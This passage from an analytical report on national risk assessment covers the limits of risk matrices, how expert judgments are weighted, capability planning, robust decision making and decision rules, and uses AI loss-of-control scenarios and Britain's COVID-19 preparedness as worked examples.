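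*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested this on twelve infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires. Risks in the "low" category differed by a factor of a thousand, but every infection in the "medium" category was a greater risk than every infection in the low one. The researchers found reversals only after they generated four extra data points from the pattern in the real ones. This was a fairly mild test, because the real data contained no high risks and the researchers had assigned the severity values themselves. They concluded that officials should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

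*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. One problem is doing arithmetic with scores that only show an order. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes an AI developer that does this when it multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a risk score between 1 and 64. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, which would produce that range, a very unlikely disaster with the worst possible severity and observability gets a score of 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A very likely event with a 2 on both other factors also gets 16. The matching scores don't justify treating the two risks as equal, because a likelihood score of 4 may mean an event is a thousand times as likely as one with a score of 1. The reviewers gave the developer no credit for having a precisely defined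 method, because it was unclear how the developer arrived at the scores.

Krisper's advice works well for river floods, but for an attack that has never happened, a full calculation can make a guess look like a measurement. Supporters of qualitative ranking also say it is simpler, more transparent and more likely to be used in a crisis. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* acknowledges these arguments but rejects qualitative ranking, partly because it can hide the fact that one threat is many times larger than the rest. The best argument for a matrix is that it gets people from different ministries to discuss the same risks together. It does this better if officials write the estimated range beside each risk, so that nobody assumes two risks in the same cell are equal.

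*What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that even when a ranking is correct, funding measures from the top down can conflict with choosing the best combination. Suppose a government can afford two of three measures. The top two would each save €100 million if they worked, but both rely on the same untested software, so there is a 50 per cent chance that both work and a 50 per cent chance that both fail. The third would save €90 million and also has a 50 per cent chance of working, independently of the other two. Funding the top two leaves a 50 per cent chance of saving nothing. Funding the first and third cuts that chance to 25 per cent and lowers the expected saving only from €100 million to €95 million. Many governments would prefer the first and third, but funding from the top of the list would select the top two.

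### Rare catastrophes

These problems are worst for events that are extremely unlikely and extremely harmful. Suppose a country of 18 million people faces a 1 per cent yearly chance of a flood that kills 5,000, and a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Expected deaths are 50 a year from the flood and 900 from the catastrophe. In the Dutch system, the catastrophe falls into the lowest likelihood class, and its E for deaths is worth only three times the flood's D, although it kills 3,600 times as many people. The manual's tenfold conversion, which is meant to draw attention to catastrophes, would not fix this, because the scale puts all disasters with more than 10,000 deaths in the same class.

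Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, argue that national assessments leave out almost all of the largest risks, including existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. In a summary of the work, they estimate that several existential risks each cause more expected harm per year than all typical natural hazards combined, even counting only people alive today. They want governments to drop the matrix and list risks by expected harm.

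A ranked list of risks would depend on assumptions too, as Boyd and Wilson show with six invented risks. They varied the severity of the scenario, the period (one year or fifty), the decision rule, and the discount rate, which sets how much less future harm counts. At a rate of 3 per cent, a death fifty years from now counts for less than a quarter of a death today. The order of the six risks changed in seven of eight analyses. Boyd and Wilson therefore want the public and a wide range of experts to debate the assumptions before anyone ranks the risks.

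The probabilities are a bigger difficulty. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 20 million, the expected number of deaths falls from 900 a year to 0.9, and few experts could say with confidence which figure is closer. Boyd and Wilson reply that governments already accept very uncertain estimates. For example, Swiss assessors put the yearly chance of a certain solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and at 1 in 1,700 in 2020. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't make the estimates for existential risks any better. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gives the more practical answer that the number matters only if it would change a decision. A government can go ahead with a measure that reduces the risk and has no downside, whatever the probability.

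Some people would give extreme disasters extra weight beyond their expected harm, so that one disaster with 10,000 deaths counts for more than ten with 1,000 each. This makes sense because a country can help one stricken region from the others, but not if all of them are stricken, and it can't recover from extinction. But the ranking then depends even more on the least reliable estimates.

A milder option is to score each test item by its worst result instead of its average. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* lets users choose between the two. An AI model that scores 90 on an item under one condition and 30 under another gets 60 on average and 30 in the worst case. The dashboard then averages these worst scores across a group of items, so one very low score can still have little effect on the group's result if most of the others are high.

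A likelihood floor has the opposite effect, because it gives zero weight to every risk below a certain probability. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the British assessment leaves out risks with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. An event at that floor that killed all of Britain's roughly 69 million people would still account for about 690 expected deaths a year. The floor keeps the list manageable, since assessors could otherwise think up remote disasters indefinitely. But it makes inclusion depend on likelihood, the number experts are least able to estimate, and Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts now put severe AI risks well above the floor. Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to a House of Lords inquiry also argued that the British assessment does too little to explore improbable disasters and risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. Hilton drew on twelve interviews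 with civil servants.

A threshold based on impact would avoid this. Boyd and Wilson cite a European Commission recommendation that countries assess any risk, however rare, that could cost more than 0.6 per cent of national income. Officials would still have to decide how much to spend on a remote risk, but they would at least have considered it.

### How much does each expert count?

The Dutch rule for likelihood takes the most common class as the best estimate, so each expert gets one vote. Suppose six of seven experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe over five years at 0.01 per cent, and one puts it at 10 per cent. The best estimate is class A, and the seventh expert affects only the upper end of the range. If analysts average the percentages instead, they get 1.4 per cent, which is in class C. None of the seven chose that class, and almost all of the 1.4 per cent comes from the seventh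 expert. The Dutch rule can therefore discount a warning from the only expert who has noticed something, while averaging lets one alarmist set the result.

Organisers also weight experts when they choose whom to ask, since everyone else gets a weight of zero. Saeri and colleagues required participants in their study of AI risks to have at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions. This kept out people who knew little about AI, but it probably also kept out some skilled forecasters with no background in the field. Organisers could instead give more weight to people who do well on test questions with known answers. But there are no past AI catastrophes to write test questions about, and someone who predicts next year's cyber-attacks well may be no better than others at judging the chance of losing control of AI.

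### Equal scenarios still have weights

Mengesha and colleagues leave their AI scenarios unweighted because experts disagree widely about how likely they are. They have eight scenarios for each of their four classes of AI risk. They compare capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each capability meets a certain standard.

This share depends on how many scenarios of each kind are in the set. A capability that helps in all eight biological scenarios and nowhere else gets 8 out of 32, or 25 per cent. Suppose planners split cyber-attacks into attacks on infrastructure and attacks on banks, and write eight scenarios for each. The biological capability falls to 8 out of 40, or 20 per cent, while one that helps only against cyber-attacks rises from 25 to 40 per cent, although neither threat has become more or less dangerous. In the old American set, twelve of the fifteen scenarios were terrorist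 attacks, so terrorism had a weight of 80 per cent.

The AI set also leans towards severe events. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, Mengesha and colleagues chose the more severe one, and they acknowledge that the set fits the British government's Take-Off world better than its Slow Burn world. Yet they rate only seven of the 32 scenarios as existential, which gives human extinction and similar outcomes a weight of about 22 per cent. Judging whether that weight is too high or too low requires an estimate of how likely those outcomes are, which the method was meant to avoid.

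Mengesha and colleagues accept that some bias may be unavoidable and prefer to introduce it openly, by choosing features in advance. They also repeat the comparison within each class, which is useful because a capability with the highest share in all four classes stays first however planners weight them. If a capability leads only for cyber-attacks, planners have to decide how much cyber-attacks matter compared with the other three classes.

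## How do governments choose which capabilities to build?

Ministers can't work out what to buy from a risk ranking alone, however carefully analysts weight the scores. The Dutch capability analysis is one way to get from those scores to a short list of proposals.

### From high scores to a longlist

The 2012 Dutch manual *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* calls for a working group of experts to consider which capabilities the country should strengthen to make a risk acceptable, or at least to respond to it well enough. These experts can be different people from those who wrote and scored the scenario, because the work requires knowing what ministries, fire services and companies can actually do.

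The group meets two or three times. Beforehand, the chair and the secretary choose which impact criteria to work on, preferably no more than three, though they must include every criterion on which the scenario scored D or E. They can add likelihood if its score is high. They then pick capabilities that could lower the scores from a standard list, and the experts send in their own proposals.

The standard list has ten headings, from general capabilities through prevention, firefighting and medical care to recovery. Its entries overlap, which the designers accepted because they mainly wanted to make sure that nobody overlooked anything. For the invented nine-day water failure, the group would find relevant entries for every stage of the crisis:

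- at any time: early warning, and citizens and companies that can look after themselves
- before the attack: technical systems with backups and a way to disconnect them
- during it: people's basic daily needs, and medical care that continues in the affected area
- afterwards: the recovery of vital systems

The group compares what the scenario demands with what exists. In *National Security Strategy of the Netherlands*, Rademaker (2009) writes that the government counts its own resources and whatever it can expect from companies, social organisations and international bodies. If the city's hospitals and care homes need 600 cubic metres of water a day, and the water company's contract for emergency tankers provides 400, the capability gap is 200 cubic metres a day. Ten more tankers could close it if each carried 10 cubic metres and made two trips a day.

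This calculation depends on a standard that someone has to choose. If officials decide that care homes can manage with bottled water, the demand might fall to 450 cubic metres and the gap to 50. Two groups with the same facts can find very different gaps, and a group that wants more tankers can get them by raising the standard. Ministers can only check for this if the group writes the standard down.

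### Cutting the list to five

The first meeting can easily produce dozens of proposals. Each member then names at most five, and the group settles on about five. It looks for large gaps, for improvements the government could make quickly or that would last, and for good results at low cost.

The group can also estimate how far a capability would move the scenario in the risk diagram by changing the scores the capability would affect and recalculating the total. For example, the Dutch grade the disruption of daily life by how many people an event affects and for how long. A nine-day water failure that affects more than 400,000 people gets a D. If spare pumps cut the failure to six days, the grade falls to C. Under the standard values, a D is worth 27 and a C 9, so with ten equally weighted criteria the scenario's total falls by 1.8.

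This test is useful but crude, because the grade changes only when the event crosses a boundary. All durations from a week to a month fall into one class. A measure that shortened a failure from 28 days to 8 would leave the grade at D, while one that shortened it from 8 days to 6 would lower it to C. A group that relied on the diagram alone could choose the second measure, although the first would spare people 18 more days without water than the second.

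For each capability still under consideration, the group fills in a form that lists the arguments for and against it, the organisation responsible, and obstacles such as a lack of money or disagreement between the main parties. The form also records how willing that organisation is to do the work, which matters a great deal if a private water company would have to pay for pumps that mainly benefit hospitals.

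The form has five cost bands, and the highest is "more than 5 million" euros. Ten tankers and a national programme of hospital water tanks could both fall into it, even if the programme cost a hundred times as much. The bands are good enough for ruling out hopeless proposals, but comparing two large investments requires a proper cost estimate.

Working group members don't have to agree. The Dutch manual prefers recording dissenting views to forcing a consensus, because members who represent organisations may defend their interests and those who speak for themselves may push their favourite topics. However, few people saw the dissent, because the group's final report went to the Head Group, the small team of officials who compared all the proposals, and was not published. The steering group of senior officials worked from the Head Group's findings report and a draft letter to parliament, to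 which each working group contributed one to four pages.

### Why capabilities with several uses rank higher

An invented example shows why it made sense for the Head Group to prefer capabilities with several uses, and why it couldn't rely on the working groups to find them.

Suppose an emergency radio network costs €20 million and would prevent an expected €10 million of harm in each of four scenarios. Each of the four working groups also has five specialised proposals that cost the same and would each prevent €15 million of harm in its own scenario. The network would rank sixth on every list and miss the top five, even though it would prevent €40 million of harm across the four scenarios. The working groups therefore had to keep their longlists visible after choosing their top five, so that the Head Group could find proposals like this.

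Capabilities with several uses also help when a government has prepared for the wrong disaster. If it prepares for a flood and a chemical plant explodes instead, officials can still use the radios they bought, but the flood barrier won't help. This may be the stronger reason to choose such capabilities, since the scenarios cover only some of what could happen.

Adding up a capability's benefits across crises can overstate them if two crises happen at once. Ten tankers can serve a flooded city in March and a city under cyber-attack in October, but they can't serve both in the same week. A planner who expects crises to coincide, as FEMA does in its national assessment, has to count the tankers only once.

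The preference for capabilities that help in many scenarios can also go too far. A proposal to "improve cooperation" helps against almost everything, so it will always do well in this comparison, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether anything has improved. Several recommendations in the Dutch government's findings report are of this kind. Better cooperation also cannot make up for a shortage of vaccines. If a capability has only one use, but nothing else can do the job and the harm would be severe, a government should assess it separately instead of ranking it by how many scenarios it helps with.

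### Planning for more than one enemy

The idea behind this preference came from defence. Dutch defence planners had stopped basing their plans on specific threats because the threats had become so varied. Rademaker describes how the designers of the national security strategy brought this method into civilian planning. Politicians had no common way to compare, say, a new fighter aircraft with preparations for a pandemic, and the designers hoped the method would help them choose.

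Governments use a method called capabilities-based planning. Davis, an analyst at the research institute RAND, described it in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a 2002 study for the Pentagon. The study defines it as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities for a wide range of challenges and circumstances, within an economic framework that forces planners to choose. The Pentagon had just made the method a central idea of its defence review, though Davis acknowledges that many defence analysts had worked this way for years without a name for it.

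In the older approach, planners picked an enemy and a detailed scenario, such as a North Korean invasion of South Korea, and worked out what forces they would need to win. This gives clear answers, but the forces may be too closely tailored to that scenario. For example, forces that depend on ten days' warning and a friendly harbour might fail if the warning is two days or the harbour is under missile attack.

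Capabilities-based planners still think about enemies. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) blames the earlier failures more on single, fixed scenarios than on the use of threats, and says planners should consider a range of specific threats. The main difference is therefore that capabilities-based planning uses many scenarios instead of one. A planner who names only one enemy can still create many scenarios by varying the warning time, the strength of allies and the enemy's tactics.

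Davis starts with fifteen possible conflicts and reduces them to seven difficult missions that recur across them, such as halting an invasion quickly or destroying mobile missile launchers. He describes each mission by its result, because a general who asks for more aircraft has named only a means of achieving one. Similarly, a planner who asks for "water at every hospital within six hours" instead of "forty water tankers" leaves room for other solutions, such as rooftop tanks, which might work better.

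Planners then break the mission into the parts that must all work. To halt an invading army, a force has to get there, set up command and communications, deal with the enemy's air defences, and attack the army itself. Davis uses a target of stopping the army within 100 kilometres, which is achievable in one favourable case. In that case, the army advances only 35 kilometres a day and gives up after losing 1,000 armoured vehicles. The defenders have the equivalent of 100 fighter aircraft on the first day, each able to destroy at least four vehicles a day, and they overcome the air defences within a day.

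If overcoming the air defences takes five days, the army has already advanced 175 kilometres before the aircraft can attack. Extra aircraft would not prevent that failure. A water plan can fail in the same way if it has tankers but no drivers, or drivers but nobody with the authority to send them. If a capability list scores each part separately and then averages the scores, a plan that would fail completely can look mostly sound.

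### Can it justify any purchase?

The obvious objection to capabilities-based planning is that it can justify anything. A general planning against one named enemy has to show that a new weapon would help against that enemy, but when the plan covers a wide range of possible futures, someone who wants the weapon can always imagine a future in which it would be useful.

Davis argues that planners work within a budget, and that preparing for everything would require a "blank-check policy". An option therefore has to be better than the alternatives, not just useful in some situation. He illustrates this with an invented scorecard on which the existing forces score 5 out of 10 for every purpose. These are five of his six options, with scores that combine ratings for two kinds of conflict, the management of the forces, and the effect on allies and enemies.

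| Option | Combined score | Extra cost | Score divided by cost in $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package of small bombs | 6.2 | $50 million | 123 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 6.8 | $250 million | 27 |
| Support for independent brigades | 7.1 | $300 million | 24 |
| Extra squadron of F-22 fighters | 6.2 | $600 million | 10 |
| Larger package of command and surveillance systems | 7.0 | $2 billion | 4 |

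The fighters and the small bombs improve the forces equally, but the fighters cost twelve times as much. This comparison makes it much harder to claim that the fighters are the best use of $600 million, even though a supporter could easily write a scenario in which they prove decisive.

The last column divides the whole score by the cost, including the 5 points that the existing forces get without any purchase. A useless item that cost $10 million would therefore have a ratio of 5 ÷ 0.01 = 500 and rank first. Dividing only the improvement by the cost fixes this flaw and leaves the five options in the same order, but the ratio still favours small purchases. The brigades have the highest score in the table but rank third by this ratio, and a government with $300 million to spend on a single improvement might prefer them.

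The scores also depend on the weights, so Davis suggests looking for options that rank highly under many reasonable sets of weights and assumptions. He doesn't think a formula can settle the choice, and leaves the final trade-offs to senior decision-makers.

A budget limits how much a government buys, but officials can still pick scenarios that favour what they already wanted. Fixing the scenarios and the required standards before anyone proposes a purchase makes this harder. The Dutch working groups had some protection because other people gave them their scenarios. The Dutch also required that any measure be proportionate to its purpose and that its harm to other interests, such as individual rights, be considered. This check is at least as important as the budget, because a government could use some scenario to justify reading everyone's email.

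### When experts can't agree on the odds

Calculating an expected saving, like the €10 million for the radio network, requires a probability. When experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them, researchers call this deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes in its definition.

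It is hard to know in advance which forecasters to believe. For the Chicago world's fair of 1893, the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate electrically, and another expected people to work three hours a day. Some of the 74 turned out to be good forecasters, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones.

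Under these conditions, the plan that is best for the most likely future may be a poor choice, because that future may not arrive. Lempert and his co-authors instead recommend a robust plan, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. In their method, robust decision making, planners start with a plan, look for the futures in which it would fail, and then improve it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future.

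To begin with, the planners list four things:

- the actions they could take
- the uncertain facts they can't control
- the measures by which different people would judge the result
- the possible relationships that connect the first two to the third

A computer then combines these into hundreds or millions of scenarios. The large number helps because people are bad at imagining scenarios themselves. Lempert and colleagues cite research that found people's mental simulations usually contain no more than three important factors and six steps. People also prefer stories with one dramatic event to those in which small changes add up, so a set of five hand-written scenarios may neglect slow problems.

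For the water plan, planners might vary how long the water supply fails, how many cities are affected, whether the electricity works, and how many tanker drivers turn up. Suppose they test a plan that relies on tankers in 1,000 combinations of these conditions, and hospitals get enough water in 700. The planners then look at what the other 300 have in common. If most involve more than two days without electricity, the likely cause is that nobody can pump water into the tankers. The planners add generators at the filling points and run the test again, and hospitals now run short in only 90 combinations. Most of these involve four or more cities at once, so the planners might next arrange to borrow tankers from Belgium and Germany.

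The useful result is the description of when the first plan fails. Its 700 successes do not mean that it has a 70 per cent chance of working, because the planners chose the combinations to cover many possibilities and have no reason to think that each is equally likely. If they had included more combinations without electricity, the plan would have succeeded less often, even though the actual risks would be the same.

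Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. None of the fixed policies they tested was robust across the futures. They then tried policies that could change as events unfolded, and searched for the future in which each would do worst, which led them to a policy with a "safety valve". *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes this, for climate change, as a mechanism that ensures emissions fall but stops the reductions from becoming too expensive. The safety-valve policy still had a worst case, and ministers would have to decide whether to accept that risk.

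Robust plans are often adaptive. For example, a government can buy some tankers now and agree on signposts, observable developments that would prompt it to buy more, rather than decide today how many to own in 2035. This works only if there is time to act after a signpost appears. If the response requires a law that takes two years to pass, a signpost that appears six months before the crisis is too late.

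Robust decision making has limits too. Planners need some model of how a capability changes the outcome, and if every version of the model leaves out the same thing, every run will repeat the mistake. They also have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include and what counts as failure. These choices can change the result as much as a disputed probability would. But people can argue about them more productively, because it is easier to say whether a hospital should survive a two-week power cut than whether one has a 1 or a 3 per cent chance of happening.

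### Two capabilities and three rules

At some point a government has to choose, and it needs a rule for doing so. Three common rules are:

- Expected value: choose the capability that saves the most on average, counting each scenario in proportion to its probability.
- Minimax: choose the capability that leaves the smallest loss in the worst scenario. The name is short for minimising the maximum loss.
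- No-regret: choose a capability that is worth having in every scenario and does no serious harm in any of them.

Suppose a government expects one of four crises and can afford only one of two capabilities. The first is coordination, provided by a trained team that can bring ministries and companies together within hours. The second is an emergency shut-off power, which consists of a law and a small staff that let the government order a data centre to switch off its machines. All figures are invented, and losses and savings are in billions of euros.

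| Crisis | Probability | Loss with neither | Saved by coordination | Saved by shut-off power | Loss left with coordination | Loss left with shut-off power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 40% | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Chemical accident | 30% | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Cyber-attack from rented servers | 25% | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| AI system out of control | 5% | 20 | 2 | 9 | 18 | 11 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

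Coordination saves €2 billion whatever happens, so that is its expected saving. The shut-off power has an expected saving of 0.25 × €1 billion + 0.05 × €9 billion = €0.7 billion. By expected value, the government should choose coordination.

A minister using minimax would choose the shut-off power instead. The worst crisis would still cost €18 billion with coordination, but only €11 billion with the shut-off power. This choice would give up €1.3 billion in expected savings to reduce the worst loss by €7 billion. That could be sensible for a small country that might not recover from an €18 billion loss, but wasteful for a rich country that could borrow the money.

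Coordination is also the no-regret choice, provided it costs less than the €2 billion it saves in each emergency. The shut-off power saves nothing in a flood or a chemical accident, so the government would have paid for it without any benefit if one of those occurred. It could also do harm if an official responded to a false alarm by switching off computers that hospitals were using.

The choice by expected value depends heavily on the 5 per cent. Call the probability of the AI crisis *p*, and let the other three keep their proportions. The cyber-attack then has a probability of about 0.263 × (1 − *p*), and the shut-off power saves

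0.263 × (1 − *p*) + 9*p*

on average. This passes €2 billion when *p* is about 20 per cent. If the experts' estimates run from 1 to 15 per cent, they can go on disagreeing without holding up the decision, because coordination wins throughout that range. If the estimates run from 1 to 30 per cent, the disagreement matters, and the government has learned exactly which question to put to the experts: is the chance above or below 20 per cent?

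Minimax doesn't need a probability, but its choice depends heavily on which scenarios are listed. Suppose someone adds a war that would cost €500 billion, in which coordination saves €2 billion and the shut-off power saves nothing. The worst remaining loss is now €498 billion with coordination and €500 billion with the shut-off power, so minimax favours coordination, even though nothing about the AI crisis has changed. Because a €2 billion difference in a €500 billion war can change the result, minimax is a poor guide on its own.

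Robust decision making often uses regret instead of the loss itself. Regret is the difference between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved there. Coordination's largest regret is €7 billion, in the AI crisis, where it saves €2 billion and the shut-off power would have saved €9 billion. The largest regret for the shut-off power is only €2 billion, in a flood or an accident. Adding the war doesn't change either figure, since neither capability does much about it. (The terms are confusing. Coordination is the "no-regret" choice because it always pays for itself, yet it has the larger regret in this second sense because something else would sometimes have been much better.)

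Prices can change the answer again. If coordination costs €500 million and the shut-off power costs €100 million, coordination is expected to save €4 for each euro spent and the shut-off power €7. The shut-off power is therefore better value, even though it saves less in total. If the government has €600 million to spend, it should probably fund both. If their savings can be added together, the worst remaining loss falls to €9 billion, lower than with either one alone.

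Mengesha and colleagues propose several rules of this kind for AI crises and have tried them in a small pilot, but they use some of the names differently. Their "no-regret" score is the share of scenarios in which a capability is at least moderately effective and has no more than moderate side effects, so a capability can score well and still be useless in some futures. Their "minimax" rule selects capabilities that have no substitute. The shut-off power might qualify if no other agency could stop the machines, but so might a capability that prevents only a small loss. Their other rules count only capabilities that decide the outcome of a crisis, only those that put no burden on third parties, or only those that matter in the very worst cases. A government that uses one of these rules should check its definition before reporting the result.

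### Should likelihood decide?

The best argument for ranking by likelihood is that money spent on an unlikely crisis can't be spent on a likely one. If the probabilities in the example are right and the government faces twenty such crises, it can expect eight floods, six accidents, five cyber-attacks and one AI crisis. Coordination would save €40 billion and the shut-off power €14 billion. Officials who prepare mainly for the most frightening crisis, even out of caution, would leave the country much worse off.

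Stated probabilities also make officials accountable. If an agency gives a flood a 10 per cent chance in each five-year period and floods occur in three periods out of four, outsiders can see that the estimate was probably wrong, which they couldn't do if the agency had only called a flood "plausible". Decisions still depend on probabilities when officials don't state them. If a government aims to reduce its average losses and buys the shut-off power instead of coordination, it is acting as if the AI crisis had a chance of more than 20 per cent.

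One argument against ranking risks by number is that the numbers vary in quality, and a guess about AI looks as reliable in a table as a figure based on a century of flood records. Countries also tend to know already how to handle the risks with good records, so a ranking can steer money towards familiar problems simply because analysts can defend those figures.

A country cannot rely on its average loss over twenty crises, because the worst one may come first. It may also have only one chance to build a capability, because passing laws and training staff take years. Mengesha and colleagues add that even the most likely scenario will probably not arrive in the form planners expected, so a capability built closely around it is a poor choice. They also note that disputes about whether a danger has crossed some threshold can block action. Popper and colleagues similarly warn that when uncertainty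 is too great for cost-benefit analysis to work, people often do nothing or do something that makes the long-term outlook worse.

Officials can find a capability gap without knowing how likely the crisis is, but they need at least a very rough estimate of its likelihood to decide whether to spend €100 million or €10 billion on closing the gap.

Governments can combine the two approaches. A government with good records can compare capabilities by expected savings. If the records are poor, it can replace the single figure with a range and check whether the choice changes within it, as with the 20 per cent threshold. It can also set a limit on the worst loss it will tolerate, then choose the plan with the highest expected saving among those that stay within the limit. A limit of €12 billion would rule out coordination alone, however high its expected saving.

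Mengesha and colleagues note that planners who trust a forecast can easily add it to an unweighted set of scenarios. A government could calculate the results with and without the forecast, then immediately fund the capabilities that do well in both cases and debate those that do well in only one. For a capability needed only in a remote crisis, it might start with the slow, inexpensive part, such as drafting the shut-off law and deciding who would use it, and postpone the costly part until the danger is clearer.

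Governments can still miss inexpensive remedies if they choose which risks to prioritise before they consider capabilities. In the procedure that Rademaker describes, the Dutch cabinet first chose priority risks from the national risk picture, and officials then worked out the capabilities for those risks. If the cabinet didn't choose a remote risk, nobody would find out that its remedy cost only €100 million. A working group would need a day or two to look at possible remedies before the cabinet drops a risk.

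## Have these assessments prepared countries for the crises that came?

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best test so far, because the British government had ranked a pandemic among its most serious risks for years before one arrived. The evidence about what went wrong is also unusually good, since Britain's public inquiry can compel ministers and officials to testify and hand over documents, which most of the commissions in other countries cannot do. The inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

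Few people expected that verdict. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, notes that an international index ranked the UK second in the world for health security in 2019. The head of the unit that produced the British risk assessment had told the committee that other governments saw the assessment as a "gold standard", the committee's chair recalled in a debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

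### Two scenarios and the gap between them

The 2019 assessment contained two scenarios for a new human disease. One was an influenza pandemic, and the health department based the other on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus.

| | Influenza pandemic | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| People ill | 32.8 million, half the population | 2,000 |
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
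| Countermeasures assumed | None | Basic contact tracing, which controls the outbreak |
| UK-wide plan | A strategy from 2011 | None that the inquiry could find |

By January 2023, COVID-19 had killed some 211,000 people in Britain. That is about a thousand times the risk assessment's figure for an emerging disease and a quarter of its figure for influenza, 820,000. The comparison with influenza is not quite fair, because that figure is for a pandemic the government does nothing to slow, whereas COVID-19 killed 211,000 people despite lockdowns and vaccines.

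Planning for an influenza pandemic with 820,000 deaths did not prepare Britain for a different pandemic with 211,000. British planners treated the influenza scenario as representative of all pandemics, but neither it nor the scenario for emerging diseases covered a disease that spreads as widely as influenza and that testing, tracing and isolation might still slow. The influenza planners took mass illness for granted and gave little thought to preventing it. The planners for emerging diseases relied on contact tracing, but only for 2,000 patients.

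If each patient had ten contacts, an outbreak of 2,000 patients would mean tracing 20,000 people in total, while 100,000 new patients a week would mean tracing a million people every week. Existing health teams might manage the smaller outbreak by telephone, but the larger one would require laboratories, thousands of staff and computer systems that a government can't easily create in a few weeks.

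### Where the chain broke

Ministers could have seen from the ranking alone that pandemics deserved attention, so the ranking was not the main problem. The government had kept pandemic influenza in its highest risk category since 2010, and its 2017 public register gave both influenza and emerging diseases a likelihood score of 4 out of 5.

The first clear failure was the choice of scenario. An expert committee had advised the health department that another outbreak like SARS was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department still based its scenario on SARS alone. Assessors could then score the impact correctly and still get a misleadingly low result, because the scenario was too small.

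The second failure was in the capability step, where recording a capability that doesn't exist leaves people with no reason to look for the gap. Between 2008 and 2019, the official risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for this plan, never received it, and is not satisfied that it ever existed. She did receive two interim plans from health agencies, one from 2003 for SARS and one from 2014 for MERS, another coronavirus disease. The MERS plan was for internal use only.

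The most damaging gap was the lack of a test, trace and isolate system that the government could expand quickly. Officials also hadn't assessed the effects of a lockdown in advance. In 2022, a government board noted that lockdown partly accounted for a 25 per cent fall in national output between February and April 2020. It also noted that the assessment of pandemic risk still didn't fully cover such measures.

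This omission was part of a wider weakness, because the assessors mostly treated each emergency separately. In a pandemic, the government may have to borrow heavily to support people who can't work, and later have less to spend on hospitals. In July 2019, Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, wrote to the head of the emergency planning unit that the method did not capture such connections well enough. She agreed to explore the problem, but the pandemic began within months.

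The assessors also took too little account of people who were vulnerable for reasons other than age or illness. For example, planners cannot tell from a national death total that poor districts will need more help.

Finally, the Lords committee found that when COVID-19 arrived, the government had still not acted on the central lessons of Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic it held in 2016. The organisers had concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic, so Britain was not fully ready even for the disease it had chosen to plan for. One participant blamed the inaction on competing priorities, particularly the referendum on leaving the European Union and its aftermath.

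In another exercise that year, Exercise Alice, officials imagined a large outbreak of MERS. They discussed quarantine, protective equipment and testing in the community, all of which became urgent in 2020. Officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak four years earlier, even though the national assessment did not include a coronavirus pandemic, so it is hard to blame only the missing scenario. Leaving it out was probably the easiest mistake to avoid, but including it would have achieved little if the government had treated its lessons as it treated those from Cygnus.

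### How much of this is hindsight?

Katharine Hammond, who ran the emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything. In her view, the system was meant to identify capabilities that the government could quickly adapt to events. Using several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than her unit had. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, also said that no amount of planning will prevent surprises.

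These are reasonable points, but a coronavirus pandemic was a poor scenario to leave out. Hallett considers it foreseeable because SARS and MERS had both occurred recently. It also met the sensible Dutch test for adding a variant, which is whether planners expect it to require different capabilities. Adding one scenario would not have meant planning for everything. The approach Hammond described also depends on having something to adapt, and the country had little to adapt for mass testing and tracing.

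The criticism began before the pandemic. In 2013 Sir Mark Walport, then chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that departments used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He raised this twice more in 2014. In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment said that supporting decisions about prevention was admirable, but it did not want this to make the document less agile.

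Still, it would be wrong to judge the whole system by the one crisis that happened. Experts across the West considered influenza the greatest large-scale health emergency, and Hallett accepts that it remains the greatest pandemic risk. If a solar storm had struck in 2020 instead, an inquiry would presumably have found that different plans were missing.

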